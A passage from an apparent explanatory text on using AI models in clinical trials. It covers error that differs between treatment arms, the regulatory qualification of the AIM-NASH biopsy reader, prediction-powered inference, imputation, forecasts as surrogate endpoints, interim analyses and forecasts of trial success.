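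Now suppose the drug does nothing for the disease but changes the images. A skin cream, for example, might leave a shine that the model mistakes for healthy skin. If specificity falls to 85% in the treated arm only, the model classifies 30% of treated patients and 26% of placebo patients as responders, although the true rate is 20% in both arms. With 1,000 patients per arm, the trial has about a 51% chance of a false positive. A larger trial makes this worse, as it does with a hidden difference in an external control group. The false positive rate is about 17% with 250 patients per arm and 98% with 4,000.

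Differential measurement error occurs when a model's errors in reading the outcome differ between treatment arms. For example, a skin cream might alter the skin's appearance in photographs, and so the model's output, without changing the condition being measured. Blinding the model to treatment doesn't prevent this error, because the cream's effect is visible in the photograph. Re-randomisation doesn't detect it either, because it tests only whether the cream changed the model's output.

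An ordinary accuracy study could also miss a difference in specificity between the arms. If it pooled them, it would report a specificity of 87.5%, which looks respectable. In a trial with 1,000 patients per arm, a gap of only 0.8 points is enough to double the type I error to 5%, and an accuracy study would need more than 10,000 non-responders in each arm to measure the gap that precisely. Besides accuracy figures, a sponsor therefore needs a reason to believe that the drug leaves the model's errors unchanged, or a way to correct them within the trial.

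### AIM-NASH: a biopsy reader that regulators accepted

The first AI tool that either agency qualified for drug trials reads liver biopsies. In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH), fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. Pathologists score each biopsy for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen liver cells, called ballooning (0 to 2), and scarring, or fibrosis (0 to 4). They often disagree. When the company PathAI compared pathologists' scores on the same slides, pairs gave the same inflammation score only 45% of the time.

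PathAI built AIM-NASH to make the scores more consistent. One group of neural networks marks the relevant features in the image pixel by pixel, and another converts the marked areas into scores. The scoring networks learned from ten pathologists and estimated each one's tendency to score high or low. They leave those tendencies out when they score a new slide. PathAI locked the model after training.

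EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets out the evidence. The main study used 1,501 biopsies from trials of three drugs: obeticholic acid, pegbelfermin and semaglutide. Two expert pathologists scored each biopsy, with a third to break ties, and their consensus served as the ground truth. Eight other pathologists read the slides unaided, with at least three reading each slide. Six experts read them with AIM-NASH, producing one final reading per slide.

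PathAI compared the aided and unaided readings with the consensus using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement and counts near misses as partial agreement. The kappa for aided readings could be at most 0.1 lower than the kappa for unaided readings.

| Feature | Aided by AIM-NASH | Unaided | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
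| Inflammation | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

*Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool passed on all four features and was clearly better on the two that pathologists find hardest. It was also better at identifying patients whose MASH had resolved, a common trial outcome. Agreement on inflammation was still only moderate.

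#### How much the pathologist decides

The European opinion describes AIM-NASH as an aid to a single central pathologist, who checks the sample and accepts or rejects each score. If the pathologist's own score is within one point of the model's, the model's score is kept. If they differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

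In the study, the pathologists differed from the model by one point on 15% to 22% of slides, depending on the feature, and by two points on fewer than 2%. The model's scores alone agreed with the consensus almost exactly as well as the scores pathologists gave with its help. On inflammation, the kappas were 0.416 for the model alone and 0.419 for the aided pathologists. These results suggest that the model determines most of the scores in practice.

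MASH trials often count an improvement of one fibrosis stage as a success, so a one-stage scoring error can decide whether a patient counts as a responder. A pathologist can catch a spoiled slide or a gross misreading, but the workflow gives them little scope to correct an error that small. The announcement from FDA (2025) calls pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation", which is accurate about who signs off on the score but less accurate about how the score is produced.

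#### Would its errors favour a drug?

EMA asked for more detail because kappas don't show the direction of errors. Aided readers correctly identified stage 2 or 3 fibrosis 9.3 percentage points more often than unaided readers, but correctly ruled it out 8.6 points less often. Using the tool at enrolment would therefore admit some extra patients whose fibrosis is at another stage.

Agreement with the consensus was similar for biopsies from before and after treatment, and broadly similar across the three sponsors' trials, which is some reassurance about differential error. However, the post-treatment biopsies from drug and placebo patients were analyzed together, and the calculation above shows that even a small difference in error between the arms can distort the trial's result.

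PathAI also had the model re-read biopsies from five trials, without a pathologist. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the model's readings showed that MASH had resolved without worse fibrosis in 26% of treated patients and 7% on placebo, while the trial's central reader had found 25% and 6%. In a pegbelfermin trial, only the model's readings showed a significant effect. In a semaglutide trial, the model's readings made the effect of the lower doses look smaller. EMA concluded that the changes went in both directions and gave no reason to suspect systematic bias.

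That conclusion is reasonable for resmetirom, where everyone agreed. The pegbelfermin result is harder to interpret, because either a more consistent reader or one that the drug misleads could turn a non-significant result into a significant one. Five trials are also too few to estimate how often a drug misleads the reader.

#### What the qualification covers

In February 2025, EMA's committee adopted the opinion, the agency's first on an AI-based method. FDA followed in December, almost six years after its first meeting with PathAI. FDA based its decision on the finding that aided readings agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did.

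Sponsors may use the tool in phase 2 and 3 MASH trials, both to enrol patients and to judge outcomes. PathAI (2025) says sponsors won't have to submit the validation data again, and that the tool is not for diagnosis. The European version of the context of use requires the Aperio AT2 slide scanner. It covers only the locked model, and a major change may require a new qualification. Smaller changes have to appear in the application for each drug whose trials used the tool.

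EMA also advises sponsors to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs between slides that the model scored and slides that went to two pathologists. It notes that all the validation data came from the United States and warns that a model's performance can decline as patients, scanners and procedures change.

The scanner requirement matters because the algorithm's scores can change when a slide is scanned again. PathAI's announcement describes the algorithm as "100% repeatable", and it gave identical scores when PathAI ran it five times. But the scores matched only 93% to 96% of the time when technicians scanned the same slides on different days, and 85% to 91% with scanners at three different sites.

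### Correcting a model with a sample of expert readings

A sponsor can avoid relying on the model's accuracy by having experts read a random sample of patients in the trial itself. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of readings. For one arm of a trial, a simple version is

estimated response rate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f).

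The first sum covers all N patients in the arm, and f is 1 if the model reads a response and 0 if not. The second sum covers the n patients whose outcomes experts also read, and Y is the expert's reading. The second term estimates the model's average error and removes it.

Take the worthless drug again, with 1,000 patients per arm and experts reading 200 of them. On average, the figures are as follows.

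| | Drug arm | Placebo arm | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reading | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| Expert minus model | −10 points | −6 points | |
| Corrected within each arm | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Corrected by the average error, −8 points | 22% | 18% | 4 points |

The last row shows why the sponsor has to estimate the correction separately in each arm. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both arms, so the false effect doesn't change.

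The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the model is, provided that the patients the experts assess are a random sample and the model was not trained on their outcomes. The experts should not know which treatment each patient received either. If the cream's shine misleads them as well as the model, the corrected estimate will include their error.

The method loses some precision. In this example, 200 expert readings per arm plus the model give about the same precision as 260 expert readings per arm without it, which hardly seems worth the trouble. If sensitivity and specificity were 98% in both arms, the same 200 readings plus the model would match about 670. So the method gives a more precise estimate when the model is good and protects against a bad one, although a bad enough model can make the estimate less precise than the expert readings alone. Later versions reduce the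 model's weight when it adds little.

### Filling in missing outcomes

When patients leave a trial, a model can estimate how they would have done, but there will never be an expert reading to check the estimate against. If the model is trained only on the remaining patients, its estimates depend on the assumption that those who left were similar to those who stayed, given the data available to the model.

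Suppose the skin drug does nothing for the skin, and 30% of the 480 patients in each arm would clear up. The drug causes headaches, so 96 of its patients quit, none of whom were improving. Among the 384 who stay, 144 clear up, or 37.5%. If nothing in the records distinguishes the patients who left, the model predicts 37.5% for them too. The drug then appears to raise the clearance rate by 7.5 percentage points, and it would pass about two times in three.

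Counting everyone who left as a failure gives 30% in both arms, which is correct here but could be too harsh in another trial. A tipping-point analysis of the missing patients is a useful check. PathAI's validation of AIM-NASH included a similar analysis. Fewer than 4% of slides lacked an aided score, and AIM-NASH still met the 0.1 margin on every feature when the analysts assumed the worst for missing aided readings and the best for missing unaided ones.

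The analysis has to account for the uncertainty in filled-in outcomes. Multiple imputation does this by drawing several plausible values for each missing outcome, repeating the analysis with each set, and including the variation between the results in the standard error.

### A forecast is a surrogate

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, usually because that outcome takes too long to observe. Blood pressure stands in for strokes, and in MASH, improvement on a biopsy stands in for avoiding cirrhosis, a liver transplant or death. A model's week-4 prediction of the week-12 result is a new surrogate, even if it is reported under the final outcome's name.

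In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His criteria are usually given as four conditions:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

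The last requirement is the hardest to meet. In the arrhythmia trial, extra heartbeats did not meet it. They predicted death and the drugs reduced them, but the drugs also harmed patients in ways that the heartbeat count didn't capture.

A forecast can fail in the same way while being accurate for untreated patients. Suppose that on placebo a quarter of patients with a skin disease are less red at week 4, and that 60% of these patients clear up by week 12, compared with 20% of the rest. Overall, 30% clear up. A model that learns this pattern is perfectly calibrated on placebo. If a drug reduces redness for a few weeks and does nothing else, so that half of its patients are less red at week 4, the model forecasts that 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% of them will clear up, but the true figure is still 30%.

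This is the full ten-point gain that the sponsor hoped for, and a trial that used the forecasts as outcomes would succeed almost every time. But only 40% of the less red patients on the drug clear up, compared with 60% of those on placebo. The same photograph therefore goes with a different chance of clearing up in each arm, which Prentice's last condition rules out. Following a random sample of each arm to week 12 would allow the correction described above, but the sponsor would still have to wait until week 12, so the forecast would save examinations but no time.

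Accuracy in individual patients is therefore weak evidence that a forecast can serve as an endpoint. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that the model's biopsy scores "strongly predicted" progression-free survival in patients with advanced fibrosis. That supports Prentice's third condition but does not establish the last. Better evidence would come from running a locked model on the early data of many finished randomised trials and comparing the drug effect it forecasts in each with the effect eventually observed. The number of trials matters most here, as it does for a prior, and trials of drugs with different mechanisms are less informative about a new drug.

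Whether AIM-NASH scores biopsies correctly is a separate question from whether a better biopsy means a longer life. The title of PathAI's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* called the scores a "Histologic-based Surrogate Endpoint", but the context of use that EMA agreed describes a measure of disease activity. In qualifying the model, EMA settled the scoring question and assumed the value of biopsies. FDA has accepted a proposal to develop a non-invasive measure as a "reasonably likely" surrogate in MASH, but the company that proposed it still has to work out with the agency what data would validate it.

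### Forecasts at an interim analysis

Sponsors may prefer to use early forecasts only for decisions during the trial and keep the real outcome for the final test. This is much safer, though it can still raise the type I error. The E20 draft that FDA published warns that in adaptive trials that measure patients over several visits, using surrogate or intermediate outcomes from patients who have not finished follow-up can inflate the error unless the analysis accounts for it. The same problem affects survival trials.

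If the skin trial enrols 20 patients a week, 240 are always waiting for their week-12 result. Suppose the drug does nothing, the first stage has a z-score of 1.2, and a combination test weights the two stages equally. For the trial to succeed, the second-stage z-score must then be at least 1.57, which happens by chance 5.8% of the time however many patients are in that stage.

Suppose the second stage includes the 240 waiting patients, and a model perfectly forecasts their results from week-4 photographs. If those results alone will reach 1.57, the sponsor recruits nobody else and succeeds. If not, the sponsor recruits 720 more patients and has another chance to succeed. The probability of a false success rises from 5.8% to about 10%. A realistic forecast would raise it by less, and a useless one would not raise it at all.

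Assigning patients to stages by when they enrolled works here, as it does in survival trials. The 240 patients' week-12 results then count toward the first stage, and the sponsor can use any forecast.

Forecasts also don't inflate the type I error rate when they only inform a nonbinding futility rule, since stopping a trial can't produce a false success. ICH mentions rules based on the predictive probability of success, which is the chance that the final test will succeed given the data so far. If the z-score is 0.5 halfway through the trial and the statistician starts with no view of the drug's effect, this probability is about 10%. A model's forecasts for patients whose outcomes aren't known yet could make this estimate more precise, but if the forecasts are wrong, the sponsor may abandon a drug that works.

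### Forecasting whether a trial will succeed

Predictive probability uses a trial's own data, while other models forecast success before the first patient enrols, from the protocol, the disease and the record of earlier trials. Their developers usually report the AUC and sometimes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower Brier scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

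Both measures need a baseline, as a closely related model shows. In *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) used 42,112 finished trials from ClinicalTrials.gov to predict which would have a high rate of dosing errors. About 4.6% did. Their best model had an AUC of 0.862 and a Brier score of 0.041, after they adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies. But assigning every trial a 4.6% risk would give a Brier score of about 0.044. The model classified about 93.5% of trials correctly, while answering "no" every time would have been right for about 95%. The model ranks trials usefully, but its probabilities are only slightly more accurate than using the average rate for every trial.

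Leakage can make forecasts of trial outcomes look much more accurate than they are. One source is the trial registry, because entries change after a trial begins. Suppose a fifth of the failed trials stopped early, and their entries now show fewer patients than planned. A model that ranks those trials last and all others at random would have an AUC of 0.60 instead of 0.50. Leakage can also occur because a language model's training data may include a trial's result, or because one trial of a drug may be in the training set and another in the test set.

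Hêche and colleagues set out to use only information from before each trial began. They split trials by completion date because splitting by start date would have filled the test set with short, small trials, since longer ones had not finished. Even so, their inputs include the number of enrolled participants, which the registry normally changes from the planned to the actual number when a trial ends. Some of the training trials may also have finished after a test trial started. The strictest check is to publish forecasts for trials that have not yet reported and later compare them with the results.

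A good forecast could still help a sponsor decide which drugs to test. In the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, about one success in five was false. If forecasts led sponsors to drop half of the ineffective drugs and a tenth of the effective ones, the false share of successes would fall to about one in eight, although every trial would still have a type I error rate of 2.5%.

A forecast of a trial's success is not evidence for the drug, because it contains no information about how the trial's patients responded. It may also reflect things that have little to do with the drug, such as the sponsor's experience or a sample large enough to detect a trivial benefit. A regulator that accepted a weaker p-value because a model had predicted success would be treating prior expectations about the drug as trial data. A sponsor that wants its forecast to count would have to propose it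 openly as a prior and justify it to the regulator before the trial starts.
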